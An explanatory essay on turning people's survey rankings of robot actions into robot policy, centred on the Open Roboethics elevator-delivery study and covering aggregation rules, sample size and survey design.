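# Surveying people about what a robot should do and turning their rankings into robot behaviour

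## What the method is and the terms it needs

Some robot designers use surveys to decide how a robot should behave around people. They describe situations the robot may face, list the actions it could take, ask people online to rank those actions, and program the robot to take the top-ranked one. For example, a delivery robot might arrive at an elevator with a package for someone upstairs when a person wants the same elevator, which only has room for one of them. The robot could let the person go first, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to make way, or explain its errand and ask whether they are in a hurry. Which of these is acceptable seems to depend on how urgent the package is and on the person's situation, such as whether they are in a wheelchair and already inside.

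AJung Moon, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, described the example in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). Moon had co-founded the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that tries to bring users, industry, policymakers and academics into decisions about robot design.

### Why ask people at all

A designer could just write the rule. The *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) include nearly the same case, in which a robot and a person risk a deadlock at an elevator and the robot prevents it by proposing that the person enter first. This rule is polite and easy to program, but it is harder to defend when the package is urgent and the person is in no hurry. The guidelines also state that a robot should fit its context and that social norms differ between cultures, so one designer's idea of good manners may not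 suit people elsewhere. The Open Roboethics researchers wrote in UBC News that, when they started out, existing engineering standards did not govern ethical robot behaviour, and that what a person ought to do varies with the situation and from person to person.

Advocates of surveys tend to give two arguments, usually without separating them. One is that nobody knows the right answers to ethical questions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) say the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is arguably the lack of a formal statement of the correct principles. They doubt that society can agree on one when ethicists cannot, so they collect opinions on particular dilemmas and aggregate them. According to Motherboard's *Will Robots Be Able to Help Us Die?*, the Open Roboethics researchers started from the premise that robotics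 experts do not know the right answer either.

The other argument is about who deserves a say. *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2012) argues that when a technology may put a community at risk, its assessment should include the opinions of the people who will use it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Motherboard that the alternative was "one or two engineers just deciding what they think".

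The two arguments for surveying people lead to somewhat different surveys. If the reason is that nobody knows what the robot should do, a large and varied group helps because individual mistakes may cancel out. If the reason is that affected people deserve a say, it matters a great deal who answers, and a thousand strangers cannot speak for the wheelchair users in the building. Neither argument shows that the most popular action is right.

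People may also disagree too much for a survey to be useful. Moon replies in Robohub that neighbours, classmates and coworkers from very different backgrounds already deal with each other every day without constantly crossing one another's ethical boundaries. A survey will therefore plausibly find some common ground, though how much is an empirical question.

A survey is useful only where safety and law leave more than one action open. The Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* stipulates that the robot cannot ride with a person for safety reasons, so respondents did not vote on that. Noothigattu and colleagues are stricter. They would let a vote decide only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

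### From a list of situations to a policy

The designer starts by listing *situations*, which are combinations of conditions the robot may face. An urgent delivery with a wheelchair user already in the elevator is one situation, and a routine delivery with an empty-handed person waiting outside is another. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the list. The robot must also be able to detect each condition or already have that information. If it cannot tell a wheelchair from a luggage trolley, it cannot use a survey answer that depends on the difference.

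The next step is to list the *actions*, which are the things the robot could do in a situation. Each action is described as one person would describe it to another, such as "let the person go first", with no mention of wheel speeds. The robot has to be able to carry out every action on the list.

The people who answer the survey, the *respondents*, learn about a situation from a *scenario*, which is the text, picture or video that describes it. The robot will encounter the situation itself through its sensors, so it may have different information from a respondent who has read perhaps three sentences.

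Each respondent then gives a *ranking*, an ordering of the actions in one situation from most to least appropriate. In the notation that Noothigattu and colleagues use, a ranking σ assigns each action *a* a position σ(*a*), and a smaller number means a more preferred action. Four actions allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different rankings. Here is an invented example with three respondents and one situation:

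| Respondent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | let the person go | explain and ask | do nothing | tell the person to leave |
| B | explain and ask | let the person go | tell the person to leave | do nothing |
| C | let the person go | explain and ask | do nothing | tell the person to leave |

For respondent A, σ(let the person go) = 1 and σ(tell the person to leave) = 4.

A *profile* is the collection of all respondents' rankings for one situation, written (σ₁, …, σ_N) for *N* respondents. If the designer doesn't care who gave which ranking, it is enough to record the share of respondents who gave each one. Noothigattu and colleagues call this an anonymous profile. In the table, two thirds of respondents gave A's ranking, one third gave B's, and nobody gave any of the other 22. An anonymous profile counts the wheelchair user's ranking exactly as much as anyone else's,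 which matters for the argument about who deserves a say.

An *aggregation rule* takes a profile and returns a winning action or a tie. Plurality, for instance, picks the action that respondents ranked first most often, which in the table is letting the person go. Other rules also use the lower positions in the rankings and can pick a different winner from the same profile. Formally, Noothigattu and colleagues define a rule as a function *f* from profiles to non-empty sets of actions, where a set with more than one action is a tie. The designer then needs a way to break the tie, because the robot can only do one thing.

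Leaving ties aside, applying the rule to every profile gives one action per situation. The result is a simple *policy*, which maps every situation the robot can recognise to an action. If *P*ₛ is the profile of situation *s*, the policy maps *s* to *f*(*P*ₛ). When the robot reaches the elevator, it works out which situation it is in and performs the action the policy gives. The elevator researchers had a PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage, do this with their survey results.

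A policy, by definition, specifies an action for every situation the robot can recognise, but respondents rank actions only in the situations the designer described. If there are only a dozen situations, the survey may cover them all. It won't for a robot that moves around a hospital, so the designer needs a way to predict what people would have said about the rest.

### How this differs from demonstrations and movement comparisons

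Robots can also learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task or guides the robot through it. For *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, contributors supplied one reference demonstration for each new skill. Some systems use expert demonstrations to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour and whose score the robot then tries to maximise. Demonstration suits tasks that are hard to carry out, like putting away a cup. It suits the elevator case less well, because people already know how to ask a wheelchair user to get out and the doubt is about whether a robot should.

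Another approach has people compare recorded robot movements. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, showed people pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins and asked which was better. Usually, a learning algorithm fits a reward function to many such answers and then trains the robot on it. The answers can leave unclear what the person liked. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, give an example with two videos. In the first, a robot closes the kitchen cupboards and serves the snacks before the dishes. In the second, it leaves the cupboards open and brings the dishes first. Someone who picks the first video may care about the cupboards, the serving order, or both.

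In the survey method, people judge descriptions of high-level actions before the robot acts, so the survey doesn't require a working robot. A respondent who ranks "let the person go first" at the top has endorsed that action for that situation. The designer does not have to infer this from a comparison of two arm movements, although the ranking doesn't show why the respondent endorsed the action. The answers also don't cover how to carry out the action, such as how far back to stand or how loudly to speak. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for its own survey of companion-robot behaviour, which covers the choice among described actions, while perception and movement need separate evaluation. A designer could reasonably use a survey to choose the action and demonstrations to teach the robot how to perform it.

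### Where the method came from

Surveys about robots and ethics are a little older than the elevator study. Moon and colleagues published theirs online in November 2011, after earlier ones about military robots and about which occupations people would accept robots in. They asked more than 250 experts and laypeople nine questions over the internet. Respondents answered yes, no or neutral, and either wrote a reason or voted for one that somebody else had written. One question was whether remotely controlled Predator aircraft should carry lethal weapons in combat. The answers might guide a government or a manufacturer, but they concern whether to use a machine at all and cannot be directly turned into the machine's behaviour.

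The elevator study of 2012 to 2014 took that further step. Moon and four co-authors presented Open Roboethics as work in progress at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, in April 2012. According to Moon's Robohub article of April 2014, the survey came from their 2012 paper and the programming of the PR2 from a follow-up in 2013. The elevator study was a pilot for a larger project. In UBC News, the researchers announced an online space where anyone could give opinions on acceptable robot behaviour, and where they hoped designers would eventually test their robots against those opinions. The initiative later polled people about self-driving cars, bathing robots and whether a robot should stop a burglar, though Motherboard reported that some of the polls drew too few participants.

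Lack of data was no longer a problem by 2017, when Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website about whom an autonomous vehicle should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Each answer compared two outcomes, so these were not full rankings. Because nobody could list every possible accident in advance, the researchers fitted statistical models of voters' preferences that could be used to vote on new cases. They credit earlier position papers with the idea of using voting theory for ethical decisions. The general approach also applies outside robotics. In parallel work they cite, Freedman and colleagues used the answers of 289 online workers to break ties in matching kidney donors with patients.

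Later researchers returned to everyday encounters. Xu and colleagues cite MANNERS-DB as a predecessor, a 2022 dataset in which people rated how appropriate various robot actions are. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, June 2026) released thousands of household cases in which a robot must choose between, for instance, mopping up a spill and comforting a crying woman. It covers the same subject but is not a survey in the sense used here, because language models wrote both the cases and the reactions of the people affected.

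Two datasets from September 2026 do record human choices. Xu and colleagues gathered judgments from 100 people on 210 domestic scenarios for a companion robot. Participants marked the actions they found appropriate or inappropriate and picked the one they would put first. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, by Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), ten people chose among five candidate actions in each of the same 1,800 scenarios, and could select several if they liked them equally. Both teams resist reducing everyone's answers to one action, which is the central step of the elevator study. Xu and colleagues keep each person's judgments separate, and Zhang and colleagues object that earlier work overlooked individual differences by relying on majority votes. They want to predict what a particular user would prefer. That makes sense for a robot that lives with one person, but a robot at a public elevator meets strangers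 and usually knows nothing about their preferences, so its designer still has to combine the rankings.

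## The elevator study, from survey to robot

The elevator study went through every step of the method, from a list of situations to a moving robot, with only eight respondents. Moon explains in Robohub that it was meant mainly to explore how researchers might collect people's views on robot behaviour, and only secondarily to settle elevator etiquette. The study is still worth following closely because its results are simple enough to check by hand and other designers could easily repeat its faults.

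### Twelve situations and four actions

The researchers varied three conditions. The mail was urgent or non-urgent. The person had empty hands, was carrying something heavy, or was in a wheelchair. And the person was waiting when the robot reached the elevator or already inside when the door opened. The survey had one question for each of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations.

Because the study used every combination, each situation with urgent mail has a matching one that differs only in the mail, so the wheelchair or the person's position can't explain a difference between the two. If the researchers had asked only about an urgent delivery with an empty-handed person and a routine delivery with a wheelchair user, they could not have told which condition people were responding to.

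In every situation, respondents ranked four actions:

- Yield: the robot tells the person, "Go ahead. I will ride the next one."
- Do nothing: the robot stays standing by the elevator.
- Ask the person to leave: the robot announces that it has urgent mail and needs the elevator, adds "Please exit the elevator", and rides once the person is out.
- Open a dialogue: the robot tells the person that it is on an urgent mission and asks whether they are in a hurry.

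These actions differ both in who gets the elevator and in what the robot says. If the person is already inside, yielding and doing nothing probably both leave the robot in the hall, and the only difference is that the robot explains itself when it yields. Opening a dialogue doesn't settle who rides.

### What the respondents preferred

From the rankings, the researchers calculated the most and least appropriate action in each situation. Moon reports these results in Robohub as two general statements, which fill in all twelve situations:

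| Person | Place | Urgent mail: most appropriate | Urgent mail: least appropriate | Non-urgent mail: most appropriate | Non-urgent mail: least appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | waiting | dialogue | do nothing | yield | ask to leave |
| Empty-handed | inside | dialogue | do nothing | yield | ask to leave |
| Heavy items | waiting | dialogue | do nothing | yield | ask to leave |
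| Heavy items | inside | dialogue | do nothing | yield | ask to leave |
| Wheelchair | waiting | dialogue | do nothing | yield | ask to leave |
| Wheelchair | inside | dialogue | do nothing | yield | ask to leave |

All six rows are the same, so the table reduces to one rule: the robot should open a dialogue if the mail is urgent and yield otherwise. The kind of person and their position make no difference to the best or worst action.

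The wheelchair rows are a little surprising. Moon suggests that a wheelchair user already in the elevator, who can't take the stairs, may not feel obligated to get out for another person, let alone a robot. Yet when the mail was urgent, the group considered it worse for the robot to stand silently than to ask that person to leave. Moon doesn't report the respondents' reasons, but they may have found a silent robot at an open door unsettling or thought it was failing at its job.

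Moon also doesn't report the order of the two middle actions, which the wheelchair may have affected. With urgent mail, those actions are yielding and asking the person to leave. Respondents could have ranked asking second when the person was empty-handed and third when the person was in a wheelchair, and the table above would look the same. The order would be useful to a designer, because a robot that gets no answer to its question needs a second choice.

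### From rankings to a moving robot

The researchers then used the survey results to train a learning algorithm. The algorithm tried different actions in each situation, receiving the largest reward for the action respondents considered most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they considered least appropriate. For an urgent delivery, it might first stand still and get the largest penalty. Later it might open a dialogue, get the largest reward, and become more likely to choose that action. Training continued until the algorithm consistently chose the most appropriate action in every situation.

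Moon doesn't give the reward values or explain what reward the two middle actions received. This hardly affects the finished policy. As long as the survey's top-ranked action gets the highest reward in each situation, successful training reproduces the table the researchers already had, which they could have copied directly into the robot.

The researchers used the PR2 in the University of British Columbia's robotics laboratory. They programmed it to detect the surveyed situation that most closely matched its surroundings and then perform the action respondents had favoured there. This is more practical than requiring an exact match, since a real hallway will contain people who fit none of the descriptions, such as someone on crutches or a parent with a pushchair. Moon does not describe how the PR2 recognised a wheelchair, how often it was right or how many times the researchers ran it.

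Because the robot's action depends only on urgency under this policy, most recognition errors would be harmless. A PR2 that mistook a wheelchair for a heavy box would still follow the survey results. Whoever sends the package can enter its urgency, so the robot doesn't need to detect it. The demonstration is therefore decent evidence that a robot can carry out a policy taken from a survey, but much weaker evidence that a robot can tell a dozen social situations apart when its behaviour depends on doing so.

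Two of the researchers, Ergun Calisgan and Moon, took the work to Stanford Law School in April 2013. Robohub's *We Robot* (2013), the site's coverage of that year's conference, lists them on a panel called "Designing Values", with the paper on programming the robot as related reading.

### How much eight people can show

Moon names the winning actions in Robohub but doesn't give the vote counts. With eight respondents and four actions, the action with the most first places could have all eight, or only three if the others got two, two and one. A designer would want to know the count before programming a robot.

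Suppose five of the eight ranked dialogue first in one situation. If they were a random sample of some population, the exact 95% interval for the share of that population who would rank it first would run from about 24% to 91%. If the true share were at the lower end, a sample of eight would include five or more such people only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the sample would include five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Five out of eight is therefore compatible with three quarters of the population ranking something else first. Even if all eight had ranked dialogue first, the lower end would be only about 63%. With 400 respondents and the same five-eighths share, the interval would extend about five percentage points either side.

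These figures are valid only if the sample was random, and Moon doesn't report who the eight people were or how the researchers found them. The Open Roboethics Institute says on its website that the study managed to bring "the moral and social norms of the stakeholders" into the robot's design. That claim seems too strong for a survey of eight people. Four of the twelve situations involve a wheelchair user, and neither Moon nor the institute says whether any respondent used a wheelchair.

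The results are consistent enough that the respondents were probably not answering carelessly. If they had ranked the actions at random, and each action were equally likely to win, the chance of one action winning all six urgent situations would be about 1 in 1,000. But the same eight people considered all twelve situations, so the sample for conclusions about the public is still eight. Someone who believes that robots should explain themselves may put dialogue first six times, which clarifies that person's view without adding anybody else's.

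The evidence for an effect of urgency could be stronger than the evidence for any single winner. Each respondent considered both kinds of mail, so the researchers could have counted how many people switched from yielding to dialogue when the mail became urgent, but Moon doesn't report that number. If switches in either direction were equally likely, eight people who switched would all do so in the same direction only once in 128 times. If five switched the same way and the other three kept their first choice, the chance would be 1 in 16, which is much less convincing.

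The finding that the person made no difference is the least certain. If 70% of a population would rank dialogue first for an empty-handed person and only 50% would do so for a wheelchair user, a sample of eight would include about five or six such people in the first case and about four in the second. Dialogue could easily win both times, and a table of winners would not show the real difference. Moon writes that this kind of research can reveal which variables matter, and mentions the urgency of the task and the needs of the people nearby. A larger survey might well show that both matter, but the pilot's reported results show only an effect of urgency.

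Moon also doesn't say which aggregation rule the researchers used to calculate the most and least appropriate actions from the rankings. They may have used plurality, averaged the positions or done something else. With so few people, one respondent can decide the result.

The researchers wanted more participants. *Roboethics info Database* (2013), a notice in the journal *Industrial Robot*, introduced the initiative as a new wiki. The Open Roboethics Institute also invited visitors to its website to take the elevator survey, telling them their answers would directly affect how a robot behaves. No later results accompany the invitation, and in April 2014 Moon was still describing the original eight respondents.

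### Lines that do not fit the situation

As Moon words the actions in Robohub, the robot claims that its errand is urgent both when it asks the person to leave and when it opens a dialogue. The mail is not urgent in six of the twelve situations, so the robot would be lying in those. Moon doesn't mention whether the survey used different wording for them.

If the wording stayed the same, it affects the study's main result. Respondents may have wanted the robot to yield with non-urgent mail because that mail can wait, but they may also have ranked dialogue lower because it involved a false excuse. The only honest actions left would have been yielding and doing nothing, and yielding is more polite. Respondents who would have been happy with "I have some mail to deliver, are you in a hurry?" could not have chosen it. The low ranking for asking the person to leave has the same problem, since respondents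 could have objected to the request, the lie or both.

"Please exit the elevator" is also a strange thing to say to someone still waiting outside. Moon opens the article with a more sensible request for that case, asking the person to take the next elevator, but the reported list of actions doesn't include it. The line as reported is both true and intelligible only when the mail is urgent and the person is inside the elevator, which is the case in three of the twelve situations.

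Yielding would probably have won with honest wording too, since there is little reason to bother a stranger about mail that can wait. But the researchers were running a survey to avoid relying on such assumptions. They could have tested this one by changing only what the robot said about its errand and keeping the request and tone the same.

### The case for robots that negotiate

Moon concludes more broadly that ethical behaviour depends heavily on context and communication and is not simply a set of inflexible rules. Because respondents favoured dialogue, Moon suggests that making robots ethical may depend less on principles that fix their decisions in advance than on their ability to communicate and negotiate an outcome both sides accept.

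Future robots might therefore express how urgent their task is or how much they need something. Moon was already working on a robot that communicates without words. When it and a person reach for the same object, the robot makes short, jerky movements that look like human hesitation, to show the person that they are in conflict. Before the initiative launched, its researchers had told UBC News about two separate ideas for improving robot behaviour, better communication and public feedback. In the pilot, the public feedback partly favoured better communication.

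It is a little odd to draw this conclusion from such an inflexible policy, with one condition and two possible actions. The best defence is that one of the actions is to ask a question. The person may be late for an appointment, feeling ill or happy to wait, and a robot that asks can find this out even though no scenario mentioned it. Respondents may have liked dialogue for that reason, but the rankings also fit the explanation that they saw it as the obvious compromise, since it was the only action on the list in which the robot both pursued its delivery and asked about the other person's plans.

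The work later became a chapter of *Robot Law*, a 2016 collection published by Edward Elgar that Calo edited with Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr. In a review also titled *Robot Law*, Sousa e Silva (2016) treats the chapter as a response to the need for robots that are polite as well as ethical. He describes the study as a decision model for one specific social interaction and reports the suggestion that such bottom-up projects might be a valuable approach. This seems about right for the pilot, which offers a procedure to build on but very little evidence about what the public wants.

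Anyone building on it would have to decide what the robot does after it asks its question. If the person is in a hurry, the robot should presumably yield. If a wheelchair user inside the elevator isn't in a hurry, it is less clear whether the robot should wait for them to get out, ask them directly or let them ride anyway. Moon doesn't report what the PR2 did next. A designer could survey people about this too, but with only three possible replies (yes, no and silence), the six urgent situations become eighteen new ones, each needing its own ranking.

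## Designing the survey

A designer who wants stronger evidence than the elevator pilot gave has to choose carefully which situations and actions to include, what type of question to use, how to present each scenario and whom to ask. Later calculations cannot recover opinions about an action the survey left out or from a group of people it never reached.

### Which situations to ask about

Designers usually build the list of situations by picking a few conditions, giving each a few levels and crossing them, so that every combination of levels appears. The number of situations is the product of the numbers of levels. The elevator pilot's three conditions gave only twelve situations. A designer could reach six conditions by adding the size of the crowd, the person's age and how long the robot has been waiting. Six conditions with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 situations, which would take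 one respondent about six hours at half a minute per ranking.

A designer can reasonably drop conditions that are unlikely to change the answers, but it is hard to tell which these are, partly because people don't always mention what affects them. For *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues ran three online surveys in 2023 about deceiving someone who is learning a task. In one scenario, a robot gets a child to jump into the deep end of a pool by falsely promising to catch them. When the child was calm and doing well, 32 of 82 respondents accepted the lie. When the child was doing equally well but was frustrated, only 12 of 81 did. Yet in their written explanations, five people mentioned the child being calm and nobody mentioned frustration. Cruz and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about emotional state, but a designer who dropped it because respondents rarely mention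 it could lose an important condition. A small pilot with pairs of scenarios that differ in one condition is a better test of whether that condition matters.

Some combinations of factors make no sense. Cruz and colleagues wanted to cross the learner's age with the level of risk. Their risky task for an older adult was sorting medication, but nobody asks young children to sort pills, so for the child they used the swimming lesson. This made the two ages much harder to compare, because the lie at the pool happens once and the child finds out, while false praise about pill sorting can continue unnoticed. The researchers add that even a trivial wording difference, such as "game" appearing only in the low-risk scenarios, might explain a difference in the answers. They could have looked for a risky task that both ages plausibly learn, such as carrying a pan of hot water.

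If the list is short, every respondent can answer every question. The designer can then count how many people change their ranking when the only change is that the package is urgent. However, this takes more time, and respondents may work out what the designer is varying and start responding to that instead of judging each situation.

With 729 situations, each respondent can only rank a random subset. If 400 people rank twelve each, that gives 4,800 rankings, or six to seven per situation, which is far too few to tell which option people prefer in any of them. But each level of a condition appears in a third of the situations, so there will be about 1,600 rankings for urgent packages and 1,600 for routine ones, which is plenty for estimating the average effect of urgency. The average can mislead if a condition matters only in combination with another, for example if a wheelchair matters only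 when the person is already inside. A reasonable compromise is to give each respondent six pairs of situations, where the two in each pair differ in only one condition, and shuffle all twelve.

Random subsets also help when people quit early. Cal State Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, an open web survey about healthcare and disaster robots, has four sections of 15 questions and lets people stop after any section. If everyone gets the sections in the same order, mostly patient people will answer the last one. Randomizing the order spreads the missing answers over all four sections.

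### Which actions to list

Every action must be possible in every situation, and anything the robot says must be true in that situation. The wording reported for the elevator pilot included false claims of urgency. The designer can avoid this by describing the dialogue as "says what it is delivering and asks whether the person is in a hurry" and filling in the right details for each scenario.

The actions also need to be distinct. Suppose 60% of people want the robot to ask and 40% want it to yield. If the list has two slightly different ways of asking and the 60% divide evenly between them, yielding gets the most first-place rankings.

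The list of actions should usually include doing nothing, even if it looks unattractive, because a robot that is confused or has lost its connection will probably do nothing anyway. The designer needs to know how bad people think that is in each situation. The list should also include asking the person, but some respondents may choose this to avoid deciding, so it's worth adding a follow-up question about what the robot should do next.

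A designer could look for more actions in psychology. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) describes fifteen strategies for a robot whose goal conflicts with a person's, based on ideas such as negotiation and cooperation from research on people. The researchers grouped the strategies by whether they expected people to feel positive, neutral or negative about them, then tested their acceptability and effectiveness in two online experiments. Fifteen strategies are too many to rank, as there are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so a designer could take one or two from each group.

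Leaving out a popular action can change which of the others wins, and the designer can't detect this from the rankings. Suppose 100 people rank what a robot should do during an urgent delivery. Forty most want it to let the person go first and phone the recipient about the delay, 35 want it to open a dialogue, and 25 want it just to yield. If the designer doesn't think of the phone call, 30 of the 40 put yielding first because it is the closest option, and the other 10 choose dialogue. Yielding then wins by 55 to 45, although it would have had the fewest first choices on the complete list.

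A pilot with free-text answers can reveal actions missing from the designer's list. The designer describes each situation and asks what the robot should do before showing any list, since people who have seen a list tend to stick to it. With 30 pilot respondents, an action that one person in ten would suggest has a 96% chance of coming up at least once. For an action that one person in twenty would suggest, the chance is 79%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 respondents.

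Someone then has to sort the answers into categories. Cruz and colleagues did this for the explanations in their surveys. One analyst read the answers in batches of ten and added a category whenever an answer didn't fit an existing one. A second analyst, who hadn't seen the data, sorted all the answers again using the same categories. The two disagreed on about a quarter of the answers and settled those by discussion. A designer can use the same procedure for suggested actions and stop recruiting when several batches in a row add no new categories.

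Free-text answers can also show that a question offers the wrong alternatives. Cruz and colleagues asked whether a robot should deliberately lose a board game to a child or an older adult. Some of those in favour explained that the robot should adjust to the other player's style. The robot could do this without deception by announcing that it is playing at an easier level. The main survey should therefore keep a "something else" box for suggestions that the pilot missed.

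### What kind of question to ask

The choice of question limits what the designer can calculate later. Besides plurality, two common calculations are the Borda count, which gives an action points for its position in each ranking, and the search for a Condorcet winner, an action that a majority prefers to each of the others in turn. For four actions, the main formats compare as follows:

| Format | What it records | What the respondent does | What the designer can calculate |
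|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | one of 24 orders | puts four actions in order | plurality, Borda count, Condorcet winner |
| First choice only | one of four actions | picks once | plurality |
| Paired comparisons | the preferred action in each of six pairs | makes six short choices | Condorcet winner, Borda count |
| Separate ratings | a score for each action | makes four judgments on a scale | average scores, and rankings with ties |
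| Acceptable or unacceptable | a yes or no for each action | makes four yes-or-no judgments | the share of people who accept each action |

A full ranking allows the most calculations, but it doesn't show whether respondents find any of the actions acceptable. Someone who thinks all four are rude still has to put one first. Acceptability marks show this, but they can't distinguish a respondent's favourite action from one they would merely tolerate. The designer can get both kinds of information by asking people to rank the actions and then draw a line below the last acceptable one. InterSocialBench used a similar combination.

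Paired comparisons are easy to answer, but the answers can be circular. For example, someone might prefer yielding to dialogue, dialogue to waiting, and waiting to yielding. Four actions make six pairs, and only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers to those pairs correspond to a ranking. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 28 for eight actions.

Most of the evidence on how much time and effort these formats take comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited about 1,800 online workers and assigned each of them one of six ballots and one of four elections, which had ten or twenty projects. People who approved a fixed number of projects voted fastest and generally found the task easiest. Ranking the projects by value was nearly as fast,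 while dividing 100 points between them took longer. When the researchers later tested whether voters could recall their own votes, those who had ranked did best and those who had divided points did worst.

People also felt that approving projects expressed their preferences best, although a ranking contains strictly more information. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that voters may have confused expressiveness with ease, or not thought about the ballots they hadn't seen. A designer shouldn't choose a format just because respondents say it captures their views.

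In experiments, most ballot formats differed little in answering time or difficulty. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes an experiment in which all the ballots took a similar time except ranking by value for money, which was much slower. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), online workers found six formats about equally difficult, including some that asked for a first choice and others that asked for a ranking. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reports a significant difference in answering time for only one of its formats. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) found that in real elections, voters who had to choose a set of projects within the budget took longer than approval voters and were a little more likely to abandon the ballot.

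People can compare pairs of options quickly. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that in Boston's 2015 vote, the median voter took 61 seconds to approve four of ten projects and 14 seconds to compare four pairs by value for money. Ranking a small group can still be more efficient, because a ranking of four actions gives all six pairwise comparisons. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) measured how long people took to rank small groups of proposals and found that the time per comparison fell by up to two thirds as the groups grew.

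The same work reports an experiment in Finland in which users gave ideas one to five stars. After a one-star rating, the next rating was one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After a five-star rating, the next was one star 22% of the time and five stars 39% of the time. The researchers conclude that the earlier rating influenced the later one. Another possible reason is that some users are harsh and others generous, in which case each user's ratings would tend to be similar in any order. Either explanation is a problem for a designer who wants to average the scores. Rankings at least remove differences in generosity, since each person can put only one idea first.

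For four or five actions, a full ranking with an acceptability line is probably best. People answering on a tablet beside the elevator have ten seconds, so they might only be able to give a first choice.

### Text, pictures, video or a simulation

Text scenarios are cheap to produce, and the designer can change one condition by changing one word. *Goodness behind a wheel* lists common criticisms of their use in research on moral judgment: they lack the cues people rely on in real life, they may not arouse the emotions that normally accompany moral judgment, and readers with different backgrounds understand them differently.

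A picture or video settles some of these details, but it may also add some the designer didn't intend, such as the age, sex and facial expression of the person at the elevator, or the robot's particular body. If the wheelchair user in one video looks annoyed and the empty-handed person in another looks cheerful, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the wheelchair. Designers don't need to own the robot to make a video, because it can be computer-generated. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) used a computer-generated delivery robot next to an elevator too small for both it and a person.

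The effect of video on people's answers is less clear. Cruz and colleagues gave one group text about a deceptive robot and another group the same text with videos. The share of answers that accepted deceiving an older adult in a board game fell from 60% to 52% with video. It stayed at 51% when the other player was a child, and rose from 14% to 23% for pill sorting. But the biggest change, from 18% to 33%, was in the swimming scenario, which neither group saw on video because the researchers didn't want to put a child in danger. Either the two groups differed to begin with or the other videos affected how people read the swimming text, so the changes in the remaining scenarios are weak evidence about video. Randomly assigning respondents to text or video within a single survey would have been a better test.

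The video survey took 31 minutes on average and the text survey took 15, but both paid two dollars. The researchers rejected roughly a third of the written explanations in the video survey and about a tenth in the text survey. People who are tired or badly paid write worse answers, so the video survey, though more realistic, may have held participants' attention less well.

Video seems to be a decent substitute for a real robot when people judge what the robot does. *Too good to be true* (2024) cites research that found moderate to high agreement between videos and live encounters about how a robot should approach someone. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites similar results but avoids video for scenarios that would normally require interaction. Video is worse for measuring impressions of the robot itself. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human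 Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), a robot arm's movements affected how lifelike and intelligent it seemed to people in the same room, but not to people watching on video. Viewers could still read some of its intentions from its timing. A designer can probably use video to choose between yielding and asking, but should test people's impressions of the chosen movement in person.

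In an interactive scenario, the robot reacts to what respondents do. Lee, Sakashita and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interactive Vignettes* that text and video make people passive observers who can only report what they think they would do. They had online workers play tic-tac-toe in a browser with a simulated robot arm. Each participant played against three versions of the robot, in random order, that used different amounts of body language. The software recorded every move and where people placed themselves in the virtual room, and most stayed on the side of the board away from the robot. For the elevator, a simulation could let respondents answer the robot's question and see what it does next, which one sentence about "opening a dialogue" can't convey. Building simulations for all 729 situations would be a lot of work, so the method suits the few in which the robot's next step matters most.

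Virtual reality produces the largest differences. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path. *Virtual Morality* reports that 10% of participants said they would push him when asked, while 63.3% pushed him in virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, describes the same gap in a later experiment. Results for other dilemmas are mixed. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that 90% of participants in one virtual-reality experiment diverted a trolley to kill one person instead of five, which matched the answers to written versions.

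These experiments measure what people do themselves, but a robot designer wants to know what people think a robot should do. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge in a simulated emergency may regret it a minute later. The gap between what people do and what they write is a good reason to distrust written answers as predictions of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that designers would be wrong to program robots with those answers.

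### Order effects and careless answers

People may favour an action because it comes first on the list, or judge a mild scenario differently after a shocking one. The designer can shuffle the scenarios and the actions separately for each respondent. The order can still affect individuals, but it won't favour the same action throughout the survey. Cruz and colleagues shuffled their scenarios this way.

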